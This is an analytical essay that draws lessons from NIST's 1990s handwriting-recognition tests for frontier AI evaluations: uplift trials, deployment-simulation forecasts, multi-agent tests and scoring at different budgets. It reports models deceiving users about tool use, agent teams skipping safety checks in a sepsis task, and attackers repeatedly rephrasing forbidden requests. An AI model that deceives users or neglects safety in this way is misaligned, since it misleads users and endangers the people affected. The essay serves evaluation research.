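The effects of writers and segmentation errors are also hard to separate, because writers cause many of these errors. Garris and Dimmick (1994), in *Evaluating Form Designs for Optical Character Recognition*, studied 570 tax forms that people had filled in by hand with invented details. On one version of the form, a NIST system got 10 per cent of the characters in the money fields wrong. Missing or extra characters made up 83 per cent of those errors, and Garris and Dimmick attributed 97 per cent of these to the writers,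 who had left fields blank, entered the wrong amount or crossed things out. Counting all of these as segmentation errors is a broad use of the term, since no software can find a number that isn't there. A count of lost characters therefore partly reflects how people filled in the forms.

Their study also had a useful control. Different people filled in each of the three versions of the form, but only the layout of the money fields differed between versions. The system read the unchanged fields about equally well on all three, so differences between writers probably did not cause the large differences in the money fields. One system misread 20 per cent of characters when the amount went into a single open box, and 11 per cent when each digit had its own box with an oval guide. The First Conference had no such control, because the writers and the cutting software had changed together.

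### One program on every group

Wilkinson and colleagues proposed cutting up the SD3 forms again with the newer software and repeating the comparison. Wilson and colleagues did something close to this in 1996, although their aim was to test a new NIST program rather than to settle the question. They ran it on all 3,669 forms in SD19, which contains the SD3 and TD1 forms and some from other Census staff. The program cut up every form in the same way, and its score covered all the digits on the form, including those it failed to find.

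| Writers | Digits misread (%) | Digits missed (%) | Number fields entirely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 field workers, in four batches | 2.4–3.0 | 0.4–0.8 | 86.2–88.6 |
| Other Census staff, in two batches | 2.5–3.0 | 0.6–0.7 | 86.5–88.2 |
| Census staff whose digits trained the program | 2.1 | 0.6 | 89.6 |
| TD1 students | 5.5 | 0.8 | 77.5 |

The program still misread the students' digits about twice as often as the Census staff's. Its error rates on the six Census staff batches it hadn't seen before differed by only 0.6 points, which gives some idea of how much the error rate varies between groups of similar people. Its error rate on the students' digits was 2.5 points higher than on the worst of those batches. The program missed about as many digits on the students' forms as on some of the Census batches, so problems with cutting out the digits are unlikely to be the main reason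 for the difference.

The program made few errors on new writers from a familiar group. It misread 2.1 per cent of digits written by the Census staff whose writing it was trained on, and at most 3.0 per cent of those written by other Census staff. Wilson and colleagues took this as a sign that the program generalised well, but these results show that only for Census staff.

The ratio between the groups' error rates was four to one in Grother's experiment and about two to one here. The Census workers' error rate was higher than before and the students' was lower. One would expect this if the older software had thrown away many of the Census workers' difficult digits. But NIST had also changed the classifier, so the two experiments can't show how much of the original gap came from the cutting.

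The later comparison also has weaknesses. The program was trained only on digits written by Census staff, so the comparison has an equivalent of the first row of Grother's table but not the second. It can't show whether the students' digits were inherently harder or just unfamiliar. A 1997 NIST report adds that older software had cut out the characters used for training, so that software may still have had some influence. The scoring also appears to have used the digits that the form asked for, since the totals come to exactly 130 per form. If so, whenever a student copied a digit wrongly, by accident or on purpose, a correct reading was counted as an error.

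The letters give a little evidence about whether the students' printing was harder to read, because the program had learned letters from both students and Census staff. Among the writers it had trained on, it misread 9.1 per cent of the students' capitals and 6.5 per cent of the Census staff's. For lower case the figures were almost identical, at 15.1 and 15.2 per cent. The program had already seen many of these characters, which lowered its error rates, but this applies to both groups. In Grother's results, when the classifier was trained and tested on the same group, the students' capitals were also somewhat harder and the lower-case letters about equal. So the students' printing seems to have been harder for digits, slightly harder for capitals and no harder for lower case.

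By 1996 NIST had largely dropped its earlier caution. Wilson and colleagues describe the students as a different population whose writing is "known to be statistically more difficult to recognize", and cite the cross-validation study as finding a difference between the two groups' printing. For digits, their own results support this better than the study they cite does.

It is still unclear what about the students made the difference. They were younger than the field workers, and more of them may have learned to write abroad, but they also filled in the form in class without having volunteered. NIST could have separated some of these causes by letting a few hundred students take the form home and post it back if they chose to, and by having some field workers fill it in during a supervised session. It could also have persuaded some of the field workers who never replied to complete the form.

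## Which people and situations frontier evaluations sample

In the handwriting tests, the error rate depended a good deal on the writer. The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation similarly depends on who uses the model. A trained biologist and a history student may get very different amounts of help from the same chatbot, and so may a patient person and an impatient one. In an alignment evaluation, the result depends on the situation. A model that is honest in a chat about homework may cut corners when it has a deadline and access to a company's servers. In both kinds of evaluation, evaluators test a sample of people or situations and apply the result to others.

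### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing the two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The experiment tested whether language models help novices with the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

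The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They earned an hourly wage and worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, with as many attempts as they liked.

Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and could read online forums but not post on them. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

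The main outcome, fixed in advance, was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four people with models finished all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models making success anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

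The other results mostly favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also tended to get further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a typical gain of 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests modest help and makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these people and models.

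The models might have helped more if their advice had been better. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more able to begin with, but poor manual skill was evidently not the only obstacle.

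Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with similar novices could therefore show more uplift. The 2025 result is specific to the users and models tested, much as each of Grother's error rates was specific to one pairing of training writers and test writers.

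### Which users the trials leave out

The trial's results apply most directly to students and other beginners who work alone for a couple of months in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped. A real attacker would have the harder task of finding the laboratory and the materials, but might also have a year to practise, or friends with relevant training. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. Two in five of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suit estimates of "worst-case frontier risk".

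The kind of task matters as well as the kind of person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial of biology novices on computer-based work. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Anyone predicting the Cambridge laboratory's results from that figure alone would have been badly wrong. Researchers are still working out how the two kinds of result relate, and UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a grant for that research.

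Amazon ran a larger trial that involved no lab work, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

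An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. No measure met this standard in biology, where 139 people took part. Some did for radiological weapons, and Amazon changed the model and its filters and retested before wider release. Requiring both comparisons to pass reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

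Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but not to have finished a degree in one. They reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, while skilled people could plan an attack anyway and would inflate the measured uplift. The argument for excluding skilled people isn't convincing, because comparing experts with and without the model would already account for what they knew. Gupta and colleagues also make a better argument, which is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. The trial is suited to testing that, but it provides little evidence of how much the model would help a trained biologist.

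Trials with experts are harder to run. METR notes that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Time is also a problem, since four new frontier models came out while the Cambridge trial was running.

### Invented scenarios and real conversations

Most alignment evaluations put a model into an invented scenario. This lets testers study rare, dangerous situations, but it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) criticizes developers for basing claims about alignment on benchmarks without checking them against data from actual use. Models can also often tell that an invented scenario is a test.

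Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a different method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations to check the forecast. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

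Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and a forecast can get the order roughly right while missing individual rates by a factor of three. Predicting whether a given kind will become more or less common is harder. When the rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 84 per cent of the time.

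Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, rather than with invented scenarios. Forecasts from these prompts got the direction right 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, against 92 per cent for the simulation on the same cases. Those percentages rest on at most 27 cases, since the comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. The result suggests that selecting hard prompts spoils a forecast even when all of them are real, but it doesn't show how much worse invented scenarios would do. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does compare invented scenarios with 50 real transcripts, but on which looks more realistic, not on whether a model behaves the same way in both.

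For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates of misbehaviour wouldn't change, although it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

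Williams and colleagues could find out why because they could change one thing at a time, which NIST could not do with its students and field workers. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2, and others that people had begun with GPT-5.4. The difference between the two sets of replies shows the effect of the conversations. They then compared the second set with GPT-5.4's real replies, which shows the effect of the artificial setting. Most of the large errors came from the setting, for instance from tools that didn't work quite as they do in ChatGPT. Without those, the biggest miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

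The sample of conversations leaves out business customers, people who don't let OpenAI use their data, temporary chats and chats with attached files. Like the field workers who never returned their forms, these users may behave differently from those in the sample, and someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat. Outside researchers have less data to work with. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

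### One agent and several

Companies increasingly have several copies of a model work together as agents that use tools and message each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. This was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. In a second task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract readers, and again they could not do both.

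In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's, over roughly 30 runs of each condition. For the first task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught; for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

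| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender task. A developer who had tested it alone, or as a team on only the recommender task, would have missed the sepsis gap.

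Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data or fixed the problems this revealed. Three behaviours (testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference. The model that labelled these behaviours had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have strengthened the link. The link was much weaker for the recommender. Making one agent responsible for safety and having the manager write a safety specification closed most of the gap in both tasks. All the models were Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

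In those teams everyone had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Using 77 scenarios and five models, it compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while a team that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent. In scenarios about group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

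Some of this was bad coordination rather than bad intent. In the meal and trip scenarios, the user's request had nearly always gone to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before reading it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed most of the failed runs. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84, though the single agent didn't have those instructions. So a poor team result may reflect the team's setup as much as the model.

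Testing agents one at a time may not reveal how a group behaves, however many tests are run. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In one condition all nine had the same random number in their instructions, and in the other each had a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used exactly the same instructions, and in two of the models the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have found almost no difference. But the groups did markedly worse when their members shared a number, presumably because they crowded into the same service.

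### A modern version of Grother's matrix

Grother trained a classifier on each of two groups of writers and tested it on both. Frontier models learn from enormous mixtures of text, so a modern matrix can't easily vary the training group. It could instead keep the model fixed and vary the users and the kind of work. Each cell would contain the uplift for one group of users g on one kind of task t:

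U(g,t) = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Every cell would need its own comparison group, since experts do better than novices with or without a model. The biology trials so far cover some of the cells. For example, an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild gain, which could have been due to chance.

| Users | Plans on paper | Computer tasks | Laboratory work |
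|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and beginners | Gupta and colleagues: no material uplift | 4.16 times as accurate | Hong and colleagues: no significant difference |
| Experts and students | OpenAI, with GPT-4: at most mild | – | – |
| Teams of experts | – | – | – |

The dashes mark combinations for which nobody seems to have published a large controlled trial. The filled cells come from different models, years and measures of success, so reading across a row doesn't show that novices gain more at a computer than in a laboratory, though that is plausible. Grother's table was useful because it used the same classifier throughout. According to METR, the Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so adding another model would barely raise the total. Adding another group of users costs more because someone has to recruit them.

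For alignment, the work at OpenAI comes closest. Williams and colleagues tested one model on conversations from several sources and checked the results against its real use. In a table with a row for each source and a column for each setting where the model is used, their study would fill several rows but only one column, ChatGPT, apart from a smaller test on OpenAI's own programmers. Adding columns for other products and for teams of agents could show a lopsided result like the one Grother found with digits. For example, if tests on teams predicted how single agents behave but not the other way round, a developer who could run only one kind of test would know to test teams.

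### Future attackers and the worst case

The Census Bureau could sample from millions of forms filled in by the people whose writing it had to read. Frontier evaluators have no list of future attackers to sample from. The nearest thing may be the database of past plots that Gupta and colleagues used to set some of their thresholds. It has 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, and in 23 of these the agent was used. But it contains only plots that came to light, nearly all by people who had no frontier model to help them.

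Nobody can work out a sensible average over users because the mix of users is unknown. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, 990 of them novices and 10 trained biologists. A model raises a novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and a biologist's by 20. It adds about one successful attack by the novices and two by the biologists. A trial of novices would never detect an effect of 0.1 points, and a trial that recruited proportionally from all 1,000 would include one or two biologists at most. If the mix were 999 novices and one biologist, the novices would account for more of the added attacks. It is safer to look for both the group with the largest uplift and the group most likely to succeed with the model's help, which may be different.

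An average can hide a dangerous result within a group too. In the Amazon trial, technical experts gave the 94 biology plans made with the model, on average, about a 7 per cent chance of delivering a weapon. The average would be much the same if 93 plans had a 6 per cent chance and one had a 90 per cent chance. Srinivasan and colleagues reported the worst tenth of their runs as well as the mean, but with 30 runs that figure describes roughly the third-worst run. A disaster that happens once in a thousand runs would probably not appear.

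A sample of real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have about a 10 per cent chance of including it, while a service that handled a billion would produce about a hundred such failures. Testers can improve the odds by oversampling risky kinds of conversation and giving each one less weight in the final estimate. That works only if they know which kinds are risky, and a new ability may create risky kinds that no old conversation contains.

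Attackers also look for failures, rephrasing a forbidden request many times, whereas hardly anyone filled in a census form hoping a machine would misread it. If a model complies once in 10,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has nearly a 10 per cent chance of success. To measure this risk, testers have to search for weaknesses as an attacker would, with able people, good tools and plenty of time, and report the best attempt alongside the average.

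## Scoring confidence and comparing machines with people

The main scores from the First Conference show how often each system was wrong when it had to answer every item. In a census office, a machine could instead leave doubtful characters to a clerk. *NIST Scoring Package Cross-Reference* (Garris, 1993) gives this as the purpose of rejection. A machine that makes many mistakes can still save a lot of work if it rejects most of the characters it would get wrong.

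Most participants therefore sent NIST a confidence value with each answer, usually a number between 0 and 1. NIST could reject every answer with a confidence below a cut-off and score the rest. It could plot a system's error rate against its rejection rate by moving the cut-off.

### How much rejection can help

Wilkinson and colleagues worked out what the best possible curve would look like. Let e(0) be the error rate when the system answers everything, r the share of characters it rejects, and f(r) the share of all characters that it both gets wrong and rejects. The error rate on the accepted characters is then:

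e(r) = (e(0) − f(r)) / (1 − r)

Under perfect rejection, every rejected answer is a wrong one until no wrong ones are left. So f(r) = r, and for r below e(0):

e(r) = (e(0) − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose a system misreads 50 of 1,000 characters, an error rate of 5 per cent. If it rejects 3 per cent of the characters and chooses them perfectly, all 30 are mistakes, which leaves 20 mistakes among the other 970, or about 2.1 per cent. If it rejects 30 at random, it removes only one or two mistakes, and the error rate stays at about 5 per cent.

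Real systems fell between the two. To compare them, Wilkinson and colleagues measured how steeply each error rate began to fall and divided this by the slope for perfect rejection. A score of 1 would be perfect and a score of 0 no better than chance. Of the 26 systems with confidence values for digits, 24 scored between 0.45 and 0.72. Most of their curves also had much the same shape:

e(r) = [m + (e(0) − m) × exp(−r/r₀)] / (1 − r)

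Here r₀ sets how quickly the system runs out of errors it can detect, and m is the share of characters it gets wrong without indicating low confidence.

Wilkinson and colleagues thought this was a paradox. The similar shapes suggested that the systems were approaching a limit, but they were still far from perfect rejection. The paradox may arise partly because perfect rejection isn't a realistic target. A system that could detect a wrong answer would usually change it. Rejecting digits that could equally well be a 4 or a 9, for example, removes about one right answer for every wrong one.

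### The system with the fewest errors

OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company, had the lowest digit error rate at the conference, 1.56 per cent. The company had trained its entry, which NIST called OCRSYS, on a very large private collection of characters. The table shows the error rates of OCRSYS, AEG and the telephone company NYNEX on accepted digits as the rejection rate rises.

| System | None rejected | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
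|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRSYS | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.66 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| AEG | 3.43 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| NYNEX | 4.32 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

AEG's system made about 82 per cent of its mistakes on the tenth of the digits to which it gave the lowest confidence. For OCRSYS the figure was about 13 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected from a random tenth. Rejecting digits beyond that tenth raised OCRSYS's error rate, so its confidence values were then worse than choosing digits at random. About five in six of its mistakes were in the half of the digits to which it gave the highest confidence. OCRSYS scored 0.04 on the slope measure, and AEG scored 0.59.

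Wilkinson and colleagues found it "very interesting" that a system could match a person's error rate yet have such a poor curve, but didn't explain why. The problem was largely confined to digits. On capitals, rejecting a tenth of the characters cut OCRSYS's error rate from 5.7 to 2.2 per cent.

A buyer with no clerks to read rejected digits should have preferred OCRSYS, at least on these digits. A buyer with enough clerks to read a tenth of them should have preferred AEG's system, which would leave about 6 mistakes in every 900 accepted digits, compared with 13 or 14 for OCRSYS. According to the fitted curves, the two systems had the same error rate when each rejected about 5 per cent of the digits. A ranking at any one rejection rate would not have shown that the better system depended on how many digits were rejected.

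The same calculation applies to a program that monitors an AI agent and passes suspicious actions to human reviewers. If the reviewers have time to check one action in ten, the program's overall accuracy matters less than the share of all harmful actions that it includes in that tenth.

The AEG and NYNEX figures suggest that some of the reference answers may have been wrong. Both error rates stopped falling at 0.29 per cent and then rose slightly, which happens when rejection removes good answers and hardly any bad ones. Wrong reference answers would have this effect, because a system can be confident and right and still be marked wrong. A person who read the same digits got 0.28 per cent of the accepted ones wrong, so perhaps a good part of the remaining error came from NIST's own mistakes. Comparing the images would settle the question.

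### A person's score depends on the instructions

The 1.56 per cent looked like a milestone because Jon Geist, the NIST scientist who chaired the organising committee, had scored 1.57 per cent reading the first 10,000 test digits. Geist and colleagues later explained that the digits appeared on a screen one at a time, and Geist pressed a number key for each, or the question mark if it was unreadable. Geist read about one digit a second, not two as the first conference report had stated.

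Geist pressed the question mark for 1.22 per cent of the digits and disagreed with the reference answers on 0.35 per cent of the others. These figures reveal how NIST arrived at the total:

0.35% × 0.9878 + 1.22% = 1.57%

NIST counted every question mark as a mistake. OCRSYS gave an answer for every digit and got credit for any lucky guesses. If Geist had guessed at the 122 unreadable digits and got half of them right, the human error rate would have been about 0.96 per cent, well below OCRSYS's.

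After the conference, a technician read the entire test on the same equipment. On the first pass, the technician was told to put accuracy first, work quickly if possible, and reject any character that wasn't immediately clear. On the second pass, the technician returned to the rejected characters and could spend as long as necessary on each.

| Reader | Digits rejected (%) | Errors on the rest (%) | Errors on all digits (%) |
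|---|---|---|---|
| Geist, first 10,000 digits | 1.22 | 0.35 | 1.57 |
| Technician, first pass | 3.34 | 0.28 | 3.61 |
| Technician, after second pass | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The same person, reading the same digits, therefore had an error rate of 3.61 or 0.71 per cent. The higher figure again counts every rejection as a mistake. The lower one must be calculated differently, because rejecting 0.56 per cent and misreading 0.45 per cent of the rest would give a total of about 1 per cent. NIST seems to have scored a best guess for the digits the technician still couldn't read, and about half of these guesses were right.

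Most of the rejected digits were readable. On the second pass, the technician answered about 1,600 digits that had seemed too doubtful the first time, and about 94 per cent of those answers were right. The first-pass score mainly measured how readily the technician used the question mark.

Being allowed to reject digits also affected the work. Geist usually recognised a digit faster than it was possible to press the key, so the reading was close to a reflex. A digit that didn't register at once tended to look completely unknown, and without the option to reject it, stopping to think would have been slow and frustrating. Occasionally, though, Geist noticed that a digit might be something else only as the key went down, too late to reject it. The technician worked more slowly and rejected nearly three times as many digits.

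The comparison between people and machines could depend on which of the technician's passes was used. On lower-case letters, the technician's error rate was 13.9 per cent after the first pass and 8.6 per cent after the second. AEG's system had an error rate of 12.7 per cent, which was better than the technician's first pass but clearly worse than the second. On capitals, AEG's error rate was 3.7 per cent, far better than the technician's 8.5 per cent after the first pass and about the same as the 3.8 per cent after the second.

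Geist and colleagues concluded that people were no longer clearly better than machines at reading isolated characters, "certainly not in any economically significant way". For digits, this depends heavily on the word "economically", because the technician's second-pass error rate was less than half that of OCRSYS, but a careful second pass is expensive. Mitek, a company that hadn't taken part in the conference, later sent in results from a system that read 15.5 digits a second and gave a confidence value for each. Geist and colleagues suggested that a machine should read everything and a person should reread the tenth with the lowest confidence values. They expected this to work better than either alone, which is plausible, but they didn't try it on these digits. For the Second Conference, NIST used a more practical baseline, the operators who had typed in the 1990 census answers.

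### Frontier scores at different budgets

A frontier model's score also depends on an operating point, chiefly the number of attempts it gets and the time and computing it can use. Testers often measure computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models at the UK AI Security Institute with much larger budgets than usual and plotted their scores as curves. For tasks with a right or wrong result, the curve is:

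S(t) = runs that have produced a correct answer within t tokens / all runs

The benefit of a larger budget varied greatly from one benchmark to another. The gains in this table are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
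| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models. The cyber results matter more for safety. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. Newer models tended to make better use of a large token budget, so a test that keeps its old token limit can miss a growing part of what models can do.

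Extra attempts raised scores on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured them, by 6 to 17 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told after each attempt whether its answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Exam candidates don't normally get that feedback, but hackers usually do, because they can see whether a break-in has worked. A cyber evaluation should therefore probably allow it.

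These curves have a weakness that NIST's did not. A run counts as a success once any of its answers is correct, even if the model later replaces that answer, so the curve can never fall. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer alone, and success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A model that gives several answers and can't identify the correct one is of little use to someone who needs one reliable answer.

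Giving an agent more money or tokens doesn't always improve its score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots the scores of security agents against both dollars and tokens. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with spending. Most models had found nearly all their solutions within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding new ones after 800. On a defensive test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less to run than some of its rivals. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that many more tokens made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench. When extra tokens don't help, the model may have reached its limit, or its tools and instructions may be holding it back.

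Some benchmarks still report a single point. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026) gives a model one attempt of at most ten turns and counts the attempt as a failure if the model hasn't written down an answer by then. The paper acknowledges that longer runs might produce different results. This scoring resembles NIST's treatment of Geist's question marks, since a model that needed an eleventh turn gets the same score as one that had no idea how to answer.

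For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the budget should depend on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high-budget end of the curve indicates what well-funded attackers could do, and the low-budget end what almost anyone could. A developer that sets a capability threshold should therefore say what budget it applies to. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget the testers can afford, the developer needs a safety margin, even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

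### How long a task takes a person

Human performance is part of the unit in one of the best-known frontier measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by the length of task it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. If t is that time, METR's method amounts to fitting a curve like this to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

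The value h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, read from the same curve. Task length is measured by how long people take, so if those times are all 50 per cent too long, the horizon is also 50 per cent too long.

METR gets most of its human task times by hiring people with about five years' relevant experience on average, asking them to finish as fast as they can, and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours, the task counts as a 6-hour task, even if two others gave up after 10. Leaving out failures can make a hard task look shorter than it is. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in a regular job, because the people it hires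 start without knowing the project, like new employees or freelancers.

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The change of tasks, new testing software and random variation together raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. By February, METR (2026) considered even the larger collection nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. With so few failures left to fit, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in the fitting cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.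 In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's human baselines also mix two sets of instructions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that people working on most of the longer tasks had to reach a set score. For six machine-learning research tasks, they instead had eight hours to score as high as they could, and their average score became the standard for the model. They could also use AI tools, so that standard may be higher than people would have reached alone.

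A fixed success rate such as 50 per cent may be misleading, because people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes comparing a model's success rate with that of people on tasks of the same length. METR has made little use of its data on how often people succeed, because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Another post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, applies the idea and arrives at the figure in its title, which is about 845,000 years. A comment under the post notes that if people with better incentives did twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The horizon is the point where the human and model curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small shift in one can move that point a long way. The estimated date at which models would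 match people changed much less, from early to late 2026.

### What a human baseline should report

Many benchmarks provide too little information to detect such problems. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Judging by NIST's technician, a human score without a time limit or a rule about skipping questions could be several times too high or too low.

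*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how much time and what resources and incentives human participants had. It treats these conditions as elicitation for people, and warns that a human baseline that is too low can make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

In a safety test, setting the human baseline too high is usually worse than setting it too low. If the human experts had help from an AI system, a model may appear to fall short of expert level when it already matches experts working alone. The AI-assisted baseline is still useful for testing whether a model can replace experts who use AI at work, so testers may need baselines both with and without AI help. They should also score unanswered questions by the same rule for people and models.

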